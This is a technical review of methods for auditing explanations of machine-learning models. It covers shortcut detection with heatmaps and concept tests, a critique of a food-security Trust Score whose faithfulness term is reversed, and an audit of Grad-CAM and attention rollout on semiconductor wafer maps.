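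For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with SSIM, the image-comparison score from the randomisation tests. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" heatmap in the table below marks only the artefact. All the figures are for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop. |
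|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: shortcut and normal model, both on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: shortcut and normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: shortcut model on blurred images, and the ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

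The top row shows that all four explainers' heatmaps mark the tag fairly well on tagged images. Guided backpropagation does best, although it has the worst record in the randomisation tests.

An auditor who has only clean images has to rely on the shortcut model's heatmaps looking wrong in some way. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps do not give a clear warning. This comparison is the least convincing of the set, because the two models' heatmaps did differ. Their similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on the researchers' own scale.

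But an auditor with a single model has nothing to compare it with. The measures also don't compare two normal models trained from different seeds, which might differ just as much.

The false alarms came from the normal models, which did not use the tag. Their heatmaps for tagged images still resembled the tag-only ideal, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for shortcut models and 0.76 for normal ones, so the normal models appeared to rely on the tag slightly more. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

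Gradient-based heatmaps may highlight sharp-edged lettering regardless of what the model has learned. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. Some of the alarms may also be partly correct, because the researchers defined a normal model by its final answers, and a tag can shift a model's scores slightly without changing the class it predicts.

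### Why the blur is harder to see

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, but not which feature there the model is using. A planted tag has its own outline, so an auditor who sees a bright patch over it can easily guess the shortcut. A blur has no outline and instead reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Even an ideal heatmap would only highlight the whole blurred background, which an auditor could read as reliance on scenery, texture or lighting. Gradient-based heatmaps also tend to highlight edges, which blurring removes.

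The blur scores were accordingly low, from 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays. An appendix table gives much higher scores for the same task (0.49 to 0.92) under an unexplained label, which makes the drop less certain. A planted colour cast, one of the artefacts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), should raise the same difficulty because it also has no outline.

### Concepts, training images and human judges

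TCAV detected the hospital tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for shortcut and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV can find the tag only if the user thinks to test for it. The researchers also tried a method that cuts images into segments and proposes concepts automatically. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

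Training-point ranking worked for all three artefacts, including the blur, if the auditor started from a test image that contained the artefact. The highest-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. But more of them also came from the test image's class, which an auditor could easily take as a sign of a healthy model.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. For shortcut models, the median ratings were:

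| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut models. Without a warning, the explanations still had some effect, lowering ratings from 4 to 3. For SmoothGrad and TCAV, that 3 was also one point below the unwarned rating for normal models. With training-point ranking, people also gave normal models a 3, so their lower ratings may reflect general caution.

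### Known and unknown artefacts

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible artefact if the auditor already knows what the artefact is. The auditor can then collect images that contain it and request explanations for the class it is linked to, which an auditor who did not know about the artefact would do only by chance.

The horse tag only seems to contradict this, because the researchers had images containing the shortcut even though they did not know to look for it. A fifth of their horse images carried the tag, so any routine check of horse heatmaps would include some that had it. Detection is hardest when the auditor does not know what the shortcut is and has no images that contain it, for example because the test images come from a hospital that does not use tags.

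A heatmap sometimes hints at a shortcut even when the image doesn't contain it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier whose training pictures of automobiles had a white square in the corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on that corner in 100% of the marked images and 92% of the clean ones. For a simpler saliency map, the figures were 96% and 56%. An auditor might well ask why an empty corner mattered so much. According to the book, these tools can expose a shortcut, but "only if you know to check".

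### A detector trained on explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how the earlier experiment measured success. In a test with artificial explainers, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the measure for known artefacts, and a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. Similarity scores also have different units for different types of explanation, so a heatmap's score can't be compared with that of a training-point ranking.

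The researchers replaced the human auditor with a second classifier, the detector, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations gave it no usable information. The perfect heatmap scored 0.82 and the noise 0.51.

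The real explainers all scored above 0.5. The models classified simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, and the artefacts were a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
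| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right, even for clean images from classes unrelated to the artefact. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would reveal the shortcut to a person. So heatmaps can contain information about an unknown shortcut that people fail to notice, which makes the user study's negative result less conclusive than it looks.

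However, an auditor who has one model and no clean comparison model could not use this detector, because building it takes many models already labelled as shortcut or clean. The auditor would have to choose an artefact to make the shortcut models and would need data without that artefact to make the clean ones. Someone with such data could simply test the suspect model on it and see whether accuracy falls. The auditor could instead plant a range of common artefacts and hope that the detector also recognises others, but the published scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same artefact. Very different models can also provably receive the same attribution, and no detector that reads only attributions could then tell them apart.

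### Searching without a clean model

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built a search for shortcuts that needs no clean model. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound came with another, such as applause with laughter. Their software silences short segments of a clip to find the ones that most affect the classifier's output, and keeps only those. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur within one class and not in the others. A description counts if at least three of the models agree on it.

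The classifiers learned four of the five planted pairings as shortcuts. For example, recall for liquid sounds fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the test clips no longer contained female speech. The search clearly identified the planted sound in three of the four: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds paired with wind, it returned only "continuous sound", which a listener would have to investigate. It identified no planted sound for the classifiers trained on clean data or for the fifth pairing, a dog with a clock, which the classifier had not learned.

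The search also returned two odd descriptions, "beep" and "explosion", for the clean applause classifier. The researchers trace the beep to music cut off abruptly in the clips, and the explosion to a model misidentifying dense applause. An auditor unfamiliar with the clips could take either for a shortcut. Still, this experiment gives better evidence than the 2022 one that explanations can reveal a shortcut without anyone naming it first, although it covers only five pairings of easily recognisable sounds.

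### Cows, camels and explanations as hypotheses

After seeing the heatmap, the researchers who found the horse tag erased it and pasted it elsewhere. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) generalize this approach in *From Explainable to Explained AI*. They regard a heatmap as a measurement, and define an explanation as a description in words that predicts what the model will do on new inputs. An explanation should be open to criticism, hard to alter without losing its predictive power, and independent of its proposer's authority.

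Their example is a classifier trained on cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on similar test pictures and fails elsewhere. One hypothesis is that it recognises the animal, and another is that it recognises the background. They predict the following answers:

| Picture | If it uses the animal | If it uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | cow | cow |
| Camel in a desert | camel | camel |
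| Cow in a desert | cow | camel |
| Camel in a meadow | camel | cow |

The original test set contains only the top two kinds of picture, so accuracy on it cannot separate the hypotheses, but adding a few pictures of the other two kinds can. This test works even if the heatmap that pointed to the background was unfaithful, because the auditor observes the model's answers directly. The auditor can therefore gather evidence for or against claim 2, that the model relies on suitable evidence, without first establishing claim 1.

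Schirris and colleagues applied the idea to a published model that estimates risk from microscope images of colorectal cancer. They drew up an explanation from the published analyses and tested three parts of it by moving a small window across the tissue, so that one feature gradually entered the frame. The explanation predicted that healthy glands and immune cells would lower the risk score. Healthy glands raised it instead, and immune cells raised it in the example shown but had inconsistent effects elsewhere. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells raised it, as predicted. Moving a window changes more than one feature at a time, so these tests isolate a feature less well than erasing a tag does, but they still showed that a plausible explanation was incomplete.

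*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both proposing and testing possible shortcuts in text classification. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a sentence contains the pattern. The software keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label. Another language model then edits each pattern out while preserving the meaning that determines the label, and the software records whether the classifier's probability for that label falls.

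The editing step matters because a model may not use every pattern in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this doesn't show whether any particular classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns that reached this stage, the tests confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. The tests confirmed no patterns on a sentiment task.

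Such tests cover only the shortcuts that a person or program has proposed. Suppose the camel photographs also came from a different camera. A classifier that relied on traces of that camera could still correctly label new pictures of camels in meadows taken with it, and so pass a test for reliance on the background.

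## An audit of food-security predictions with a single trust score

Most of the tests described so far measure one property of an explanation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, by Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, measures two and combines them in one number. The researchers had earlier used SHAP and LIME to explain food-security predictions for Madagascar's 23 regions and noticed that explanations for nearly identical inputs often differed. Policymakers and nutrition officers were supposed to act on these explanations, so the researchers built a way to audit the explanations.

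The dataset has 253 records with 83 features, covering climate, farming, prices, nutrition and population. The models predict which of four classes of chronic malnutrition each record belongs to: Acceptable (3 records), Precarious (85), Alarming (114) or Critical (51). The researchers trained a random forest (which averages many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one by one to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. They also trained a regularised version of each, restrained from fitting the training data too closely. They then audited SHAP and LIME on all six models, using 30 of the 45 test records.

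The three original models had test AUCs of 0.992 to 0.999. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random member of a class a higher score than a random non-member, here averaged over the four classes. These scores are less impressive than they look, partly because the test set can hold only about one of the three Acceptable records. The dataset also includes rates of child stunting, the usual measure of chronic malnutrition, so the models may have had something close to the answer among their inputs.

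### How the Trust Score works

To measure input stability, which the researchers call robustness, the audit adds small random noise δ to a record ten times and compares the explanations:

R(x) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ D(E(x), E(x + δᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, N

E is the attribution, rescaled to sum to 1, and N is 10. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of shares p and q lie from their midpoint m:

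D(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

It is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for explanations with no feature in common. A large change in an explanation can lower R only slightly. If noise changed the attribution in the running example from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 0), the two features would swap ranks, but R would still be 0.92.

For faithfulness, or fidelity in the audit's terms, the software runs a form of deletion test that fills the k top-ranked features with their averages:

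Fₖ(x) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. F is the mean of Fₖ for k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82. The Trust Score is then

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

and both weights are 0.5 unless the auditor changes them.

### Explanations with no important features

For some records, SHAP gave all 83 features of the XGBoost model an importance of exactly zero. The rescaling step divides by the sum of the importances, so it failed on these records. Ralinirina and colleagues fixed this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every feature's importance, and they describe the effect on the numbers as negligible.

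That is true for an ordinary attribution but not for an empty one. After the fix, each of the 83 zeros becomes a share of 1/83. If the noisy copy of the record also gets an empty explanation, the two explanations match perfectly and R is 1. XGBoost with SHAP has the highest stability in the audit, 0.978, and some of that may come from empty explanations. The researchers mark the figure as dependent on the fix but don't report how many of the 30 records were affected.

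They interpret the zeros as a sign of overconfidence, as if the model were so certain that no feature affected its output. This is doubtful because SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so they can all be zero only if the two are equal. If a model is certain that one region is Critical and equally certain that another is not, its output for at least one of them is far from the average. Zeros would make more sense for an output that hardly varies, such as the score for the Acceptable class, which had only two or three training records. The audit does not state which class's score it explained. An auditor who finds SHAP values that are all zero can compare the output with the average. If the two differ, the zeros are a software fault.

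In either case, the finding supports the researchers' main conclusion that an AUC above 0.99 does not guarantee an informative explanation. AUC depends only on the outputs and the correct labels, so it can't detect an empty attribution.

### The faithfulness score runs backwards

Suppose removing the top features lowers a model's output from 0.9 to 0.2. The explanation has found features that matter, yet F is only 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. If the output falls only to 0.89, the features hardly matter, but F is 0.99. The formula therefore gives higher scores to explanations whose top features have less effect on the model's output.

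Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the score the other way, writing that a value near 1 means that removing the top features "noticeably shifts the prediction". A few lines later, however, they warn that removing features barely changes a very confident model's prediction and that this pushes the score towards 1, as the formula implies.

The published results suggest that the mistake is in the software and not only in the printed formula. For the neural network with LIME, F is 0.984 after three features are removed and 0.734 after 82. Under the printed formula, these scores mean that the output changed by about 1.6% and 27%, which is a normal pattern. If the scores were the changes themselves, removing three features would have changed the output by 98% and removing 82 by only 73%. F is lower at the last removal level than at the first in eleven of the twelve rows and constant in the other.

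Other papers state whether a large or small change is good. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual tests. Comprehensiveness is a form of the deletion test, so a large change is good. Sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked features first, so a small change is good. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction but calls the measures Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. A score of one minus the change would suit a test that keeps the top features and removes the rest, so the audit may have combined that test's formula with the deletion test's procedure.

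The table below shows how the Trust Score changes when 1 − F replaces F. The last column is this report's own calculation from the audit's published figures, using equal weights.

| Model and explainer | Stability R | Mean F | Published Trust Score | Score with 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
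| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.43 |

For the neural network, LIME has the higher published score (0.812 to SHAP's 0.729), but SHAP has the higher corrected score (0.47 to 0.43). The results at individual removal levels explain the reversal. Replacing 82 of the 83 features changes the network's output by about 27% under either explainer, but replacing only the top three changes it by 16% for SHAP and less than 2% for LIME. Ralinirina and colleagues nevertheless describe LIME's top three features as "genuinely important" to the network.

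The correction also affects their finding that regularisation improved the Trust Score for all six pairs. With 1 − F, the score falls for both XGBoost pairs and for the neural network with SHAP, and hardly changes for the other three. (For LIME, this uses stability values worked back from the published Trust Scores.)

Like the deletion area, F is better suited to comparing explainers on one model than to comparing models, whether higher or lower values are better. The corrected column is therefore good evidence that SHAP is more faithful than LIME for the neural network, but it doesn't show that XGBoost has better explanations than the random forest. To make models comparable, Edin and colleagues suggest rescaling each score between the worst and best that any ranking could achieve on that model and input.

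It is easy to get a score's direction wrong, and the error is hard to notice once the score is inside an average. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that anyone who introduces a metric also publish a short form describing its assumptions and known failures. One field is for listing ways an explainer could score well without improving. For F, this field would include naming irrelevant features. In the running example with k = 1, the explainer that always answers "c" gets F = 1, R = 1 and a perfect Trust Score.

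### XGBoost's flat score

XGBoost with SHAP has an F of 0.620 at every removal level, and LIME's scores on the same model lie between 0.620 and 0.622. Replacing three features changes the output as much as replacing 82.

Ralinirina and colleagues again blame overconfidence. They argue that when outputs are always near 0 or 1, removing any features shifts them by roughly the same fraction. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier warning that a very confident model barely reacts to removal, which would put F near 1.

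The top three features may also account for the whole effect, so that once the software has replaced them, the other 79 removals don't change the output. The flat line would then be a sign of a good ranking. The researchers report that rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices consistently rank among the top three features across models and explainers, which would explain why SHAP and LIME agree so closely. But for a record with an empty explanation, the "top three" are arbitrary, and those records count towards the SHAP average too.

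A control with random features would decide between these readings. The auditor would repeatedly replace three randomly chosen features and compute F each time. If F stayed near 0.620, replacing any three features would have the same effect, and the score would be useless for this model. If F rose to nearly 1, the original score of 0.620 would be due to the three named features.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this kind of control on models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. Replacing SHAP's five highest-ranked features with their averages changed the predicted probability by a mean of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for features replaced in random order. Most of the features were yes-or-no indicators, so an average such as 0.08 never occurs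 in a real shipment. The researchers therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, and the gap remained (19.3 and 17.9 points against 5.9). The Madagascar audit also replaces features with averages, so it would be useful to repeat it with randomly drawn values.

Publishing the 30 individual scores would also help, because a mean of 0.620 could come from 30 records that each changed by 38%, or from about 19 that did not change and 11 whose output fell to zero.

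### What a weighted average can hide

Even after the direction of F is corrected, stability alone can contribute half of the maximum Trust Score and so make up for poor faithfulness. XGBoost with SHAP has the highest corrected score in the table, but most of its lead over the random forest with LIME comes from stability, which the empty explanations may have inflated.

Composite measures often have this problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for statisticians who rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that weighting everything equally is still a choice of weights. It recommends a geometric average if a low score on one dimension should be harder to offset. With equal weights this is √(R × faithfulness), so an explainer with zero faithfulness scores zero however stable it is. If no amount of one quality should compensate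 for a lack of another, the OECD advises against both arithmetic and geometric averages.

Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights requires judgement. They suggest favouring stability when staff present explanations to non-technical audiences, and faithfulness when a regulator needs to know what the model does. The first suggestion is questionable, because a non-technical audience is probably the least able to notice that a stable explanation is wrong.

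The ranking can also depend on the choice of weights. In the published scores, the neural network with LIME gets 0.812 and XGBoost with SHAP gets 0.799. Raising the weight on stability from 0.50 to 0.53 reverses their order. The audit's confidence intervals for these two scores do not overlap, but they reflect only which records were sampled and come from just ten resamples. In the corrected comparison for the neural network, SHAP scores higher than LIME until stability makes up about 73% of the score.

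*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) combines a language model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations into one score, and reports that score at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to show how much the weights matter. Its formula also reverses the measures for which lower is better before averaging, a step that F also needed.

The choice of weights can also affect results within a single property. The stability index in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) penalises changes in top-ranked features more than changes in lower-ranked ones. With LIME on the Telco dataset, the CatBoost model ranked last of four on this index, at 0.800 against 0.829 for the best, but second on a baseline that weights all features equally.

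### Reporting the properties separately

Dembinsky and colleagues found that most studies report their metrics separately, and that there is no agreed way to combine them among those that do. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard for medical devices with separate entries for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. An audit of network intrusion detection also reports six measures separately.

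*ConceptSMILE* presents such a profile in its audit of two systems that look for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. MedSAM outlines regions of medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about images in words. The audit used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and 50 copies of each photograph with different regions blacked out.

They measured five properties:

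- **Attribution accuracy:** whether the regions marked as important contain the relevant anatomy.
- **Fidelity:** how well a simpler model, fitted to the 50 copies, predicts the changes in the system's responses. This differs from fidelity in the Madagascar audit.
- **Faithfulness:** the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence the software hides and how far the response moves.
- **Stability:** the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the explanations with and without the added date or logo.
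- **Consistency:** the repeatability of the importance scores.

Neither system was best on every measure. MedSAM had much better average fidelity (an R² of 0.85 against 0.51, where 1 is a perfect fit), but Qwen had higher faithfulness for blood vessels on all four datasets. The lesion results on one dataset, ODIR5K, show how an average can hide low faithfulness. Qwen's stability when a date was added was 1.00, but its faithfulness was only 0.18. MedSAM scored 0.43 for stability and 0.41 for faithfulness. An equal-weight average would rank Qwen higher, by 0.59 to 0.42, although its lesion responses had little connection with the lesion evidence. Neither faithfulness correlation was statistically significant, so MedSAM's advantage in faithfulness is uncertain.

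The authors conclude that nobody should rely on "a single aggregate score". But their profile is harder to act on because it has separate results for every property, concept, system and dataset, and no pass marks. An auditor who needs a yes-or-no answer could set a minimum for each property, so that high stability couldn't make up for poor faithfulness. Someone would still have to justify the minimums, and 40 photographs with no clinicians involved are too little evidence to do that.

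## An audit of heatmaps in semiconductor wafer inspection

Even without agreed pass marks, an auditor can compare an explanation's score with that of a random ranking. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, by Jia, Zhao and Li, makes this comparison in an audit of heatmaps for chip manufacturing. The heatmaps for its two most accurate models scored about the same as random rankings.

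### Wafer maps and the usual check by eye

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon that holds many rectangular chips, called dies. A wafer map is a grid of test results in which 0 means no die, 1 a healthy die and 2 a failed one. Engineers classify the maps by the pattern of failed dies, because different patterns tend to have different causes in the factory. The WM-811K dataset contains 811,457 maps, 172,950 of them labelled by experts. Eight of the nine classes are defect patterns: Center, Donut, Edge-Loc (a patch at the edge), Edge-Ring, Loc (a patch elsewhere), Near-full, Random and Scratch. The ninth, None, covers about 85% of the labelled maps, so a model could reach that accuracy by always answering "None". Jia and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class.

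Papers on this dataset usually judge heatmaps by eye. Khatun, Farid and colleagues (2026) ran three explainers and reported that the highlighted regions matched "physically meaningful defect morphology". *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for right and wrong predictions. The heatmaps tended to highlight the centre of the defect when the model was right, and the surrounding noise or the edges when it was wrong. This pattern is so far only a visual impression, but if measurements confirmed it, heatmaps could help detect failures.

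### Four models and two explainers

Jia and colleagues resized the maps to 64 × 64 pixels and trained four kinds of model:

- **ResNet18+CBAM**, a convolutional network with extra units that learn which grids and positions to emphasise.
- **DenseNet121**, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.
- **ViT-Tiny**, a small vision transformer. It cuts the map into 256 patches, and in each of its 12 layers every patch takes in information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights. An extra entry, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and the classifier uses only this token.
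- **Swin-Tiny**, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches as it goes. Like a convolutional network, it ends with a coarse spatial grid.

Grad-CAM needs such a grid, so the researchers used it for the first two models and for Swin-Tiny. For ViT-Tiny they used attention rollout, which follows the attention weights from the class token back to the patches. With Aₗ for the attention weights of layer l and I for the identity matrix,

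Rₗ = (½Aₗ + ½I) × Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix accounts for the information each patch keeps from the layer before. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final R. Suppose that in the first of two layers, patch p attends only to patch q, while the class token and q attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to p. Rollout gives p and q a share of 0.25 each, although the class token never attended to q directly. The last layer's attention weights alone would give q a share of 0.

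The researchers wanted to test what they call the native-readout hypothesis, that an explainer is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations the model uses to reach its answer. Rollout reads the attention weights, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. The researchers included Swin-Tiny, a transformer with a spatial grid, to see whether Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks in particular or any model that ends in a grid.

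### Results with zeros as the fill value

The deletion test ran in 20 steps. The insertion test started from an all-zero map and added the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. For input stability, the researchers made five altered copies of each map, rotating it by up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to 3 pixels or adding faint noise. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the heatmaps h:

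stability = (1/5) × Σ h(x) · h(x′ₖ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(x′ₖ)‖), summed over k = 1, …, 5

They trained each model with three random seeds and tested 22 maps from each class per seed, or 594 maps per model. Swin-Tiny failed to learn the task with one of the planned seeds (its balanced accuracy was 23%), so they used a different seed instead.

| Model and explainer | Balanced accuracy | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Mean stability | Correlation with failed dies |
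|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.834 | 0.04 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.891 | 0.02 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.893 | 0.04 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.80 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.845 | 0.32 |

ViT-Tiny was the least accurate model but had by far the best deletion and insertion areas. Zeroing its top-ranked tenth of pixels lowered the predicted probability by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.05 for ResNet18+CBAM. The four deletion areas ranked in the same order for every seed, and ViT-Tiny had the lowest area in eight of the nine classes. The exception was Near-full, where the defect covers most of the wafer, so there is little to locate.

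A weaker classifier might get a low deletion area because it uses simpler evidence. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on 140 maps that all four models classified correctly, and the gap remained (0.216 for ViT-Tiny against 0.452 to 0.554 for the other three).

### Stable heatmaps that do not follow the defect

DenseNet121 had the highest median stability, about 0.99. Its mean stability was lower because Grad-CAM sometimes returned a blank heatmap, mostly for wafer maps without a defect, which reduced the similarity to zero. But its heatmaps were largely the same whatever the input, with a blob in the lower right or lower left for most classes. ResNet18+CBAM's heatmaps had a nearly identical blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. Neither model's heatmaps had any real correlation with the positions of the failed dies.

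This behaviour raises the stability score. Rotating or shifting a wafer map moves the defect, so a faithful heatmap should move with it, but the formula compares the two heatmaps without realigning them. For a strip of four pixels with the defect at the second, a perfect heatmap is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the defect shifts by one pixel, the heatmap becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0, whereas a heatmap that stays at (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ViT-Tiny's lower median, about 0.93, may reflect how closely its heatmaps follow the defect. Rotating each heatmap back before the comparison would remove most of this penalty.

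Weight randomisation might not have exposed the fixed blobs either. The blob sits in a different place in each network, so its position probably depends on the weights and would change when an auditor randomised them.

The blobs may come from the size of Grad-CAM's grid. For a map of this size, Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 cells. The standard versions of the two convolutional networks also shrink an image 32-fold, so they would have 2 × 2 cells too. Grad-CAM can then do little more than rank four quadrants, and a defect in the centre overlaps all of them. When a blob is in a corner, part of the deletion test also has no effect, because the wafer is round and the corners of the map are already zero.

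### Random rankings and RISE as controls

For the first control, the researchers replaced each heatmap with a random ranking of the pixels. For the second, they explained all four models with RISE, the explainer that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the deletion test. RISE treats the model as a black box. It multiplies the input x by thousands of random masks Mᵢ that hide parts of it, and averages the masks in proportion to the model's output f:

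heatmap = (1/N) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, N

A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The audit used 4,000 masks per map. The deletion areas below come from one seed and 198 maps per model. The last column is for a third control, which uses a different fill value.

| Model | Own explainer | Random ranking | RISE | Own explainer, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
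| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The audit does not scale the deletion areas in the first column to the model's starting probability, so an unconfident model would score well with any explainer. But random rankings gave similar areas for all four models, so ViT-Tiny's 0.221 can be credited to rollout. Grad-CAM was no better than random rankings for the two convolutional networks and only slightly better for Swin-Tiny.

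With RISE, the differences between models almost disappeared. Every model had a small set of pixels whose removal made its output collapse, and Grad-CAM had failed to find them. The convolutional networks had therefore scored poorly because of the explainer, not because they used the map diffusely. RISE also beat rollout on ViT-Tiny, so a model's own attention weights don't always give the best explanation. However, RISE needs much more compute because it runs the model 4,000 times per map, while rollout runs it once.

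RISE has an advantage in this test because both use zero as the fill value. The audit did not score RISE with any other fill value, so its lead over the other explainers may be smaller with a different one.

Jia and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, to check whether rollout did well only because the model's patches are small. The deletion area was 0.492, close to chance, and they concluded that rollout does better because it has direct access to the attention weights. This control is weaker than it looks, because they applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer, and the classifier uses only the class token from that layer. If they took the gradient at the layer's output, it would be zero for every patch and the heatmap would be blank. One of their illustrations shows a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny. A blank heatmap gives no basis for ranking pixels, so its score would be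 near chance whether or not their conclusion is correct.

The other test of rollout is more informative. Using only the last layer's attention weights gave a deletion area of 0.367, which is better than chance but much worse than the 0.211 from all 12 layers.

### Why the fill value changes the ranking

When the researchers used a blur instead of zeros as the fill, ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third and ResNet18+CBAM rose to first. Both convolutional networks then beat both transformers, but the order within each pair stayed the same, so the abstract is nearly right to call this a reversal.

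A blur often fails to remove a compact defect. In a row of dies with the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, a simple blur that averages each die with its two neighbours changes the three failed dies to 1.67, 2 and 1.67, leaving the middle one unchanged. Filling them with zeros gives 0, 0, 0. A heatmap that picks out exactly those three dies will therefore do well with zeros and badly with the blur. The audit's blur was wider than this, but Jia and colleagues give the same explanation. Testing random rankings with blur fill would show whether any of the four scores in the last column beats chance.

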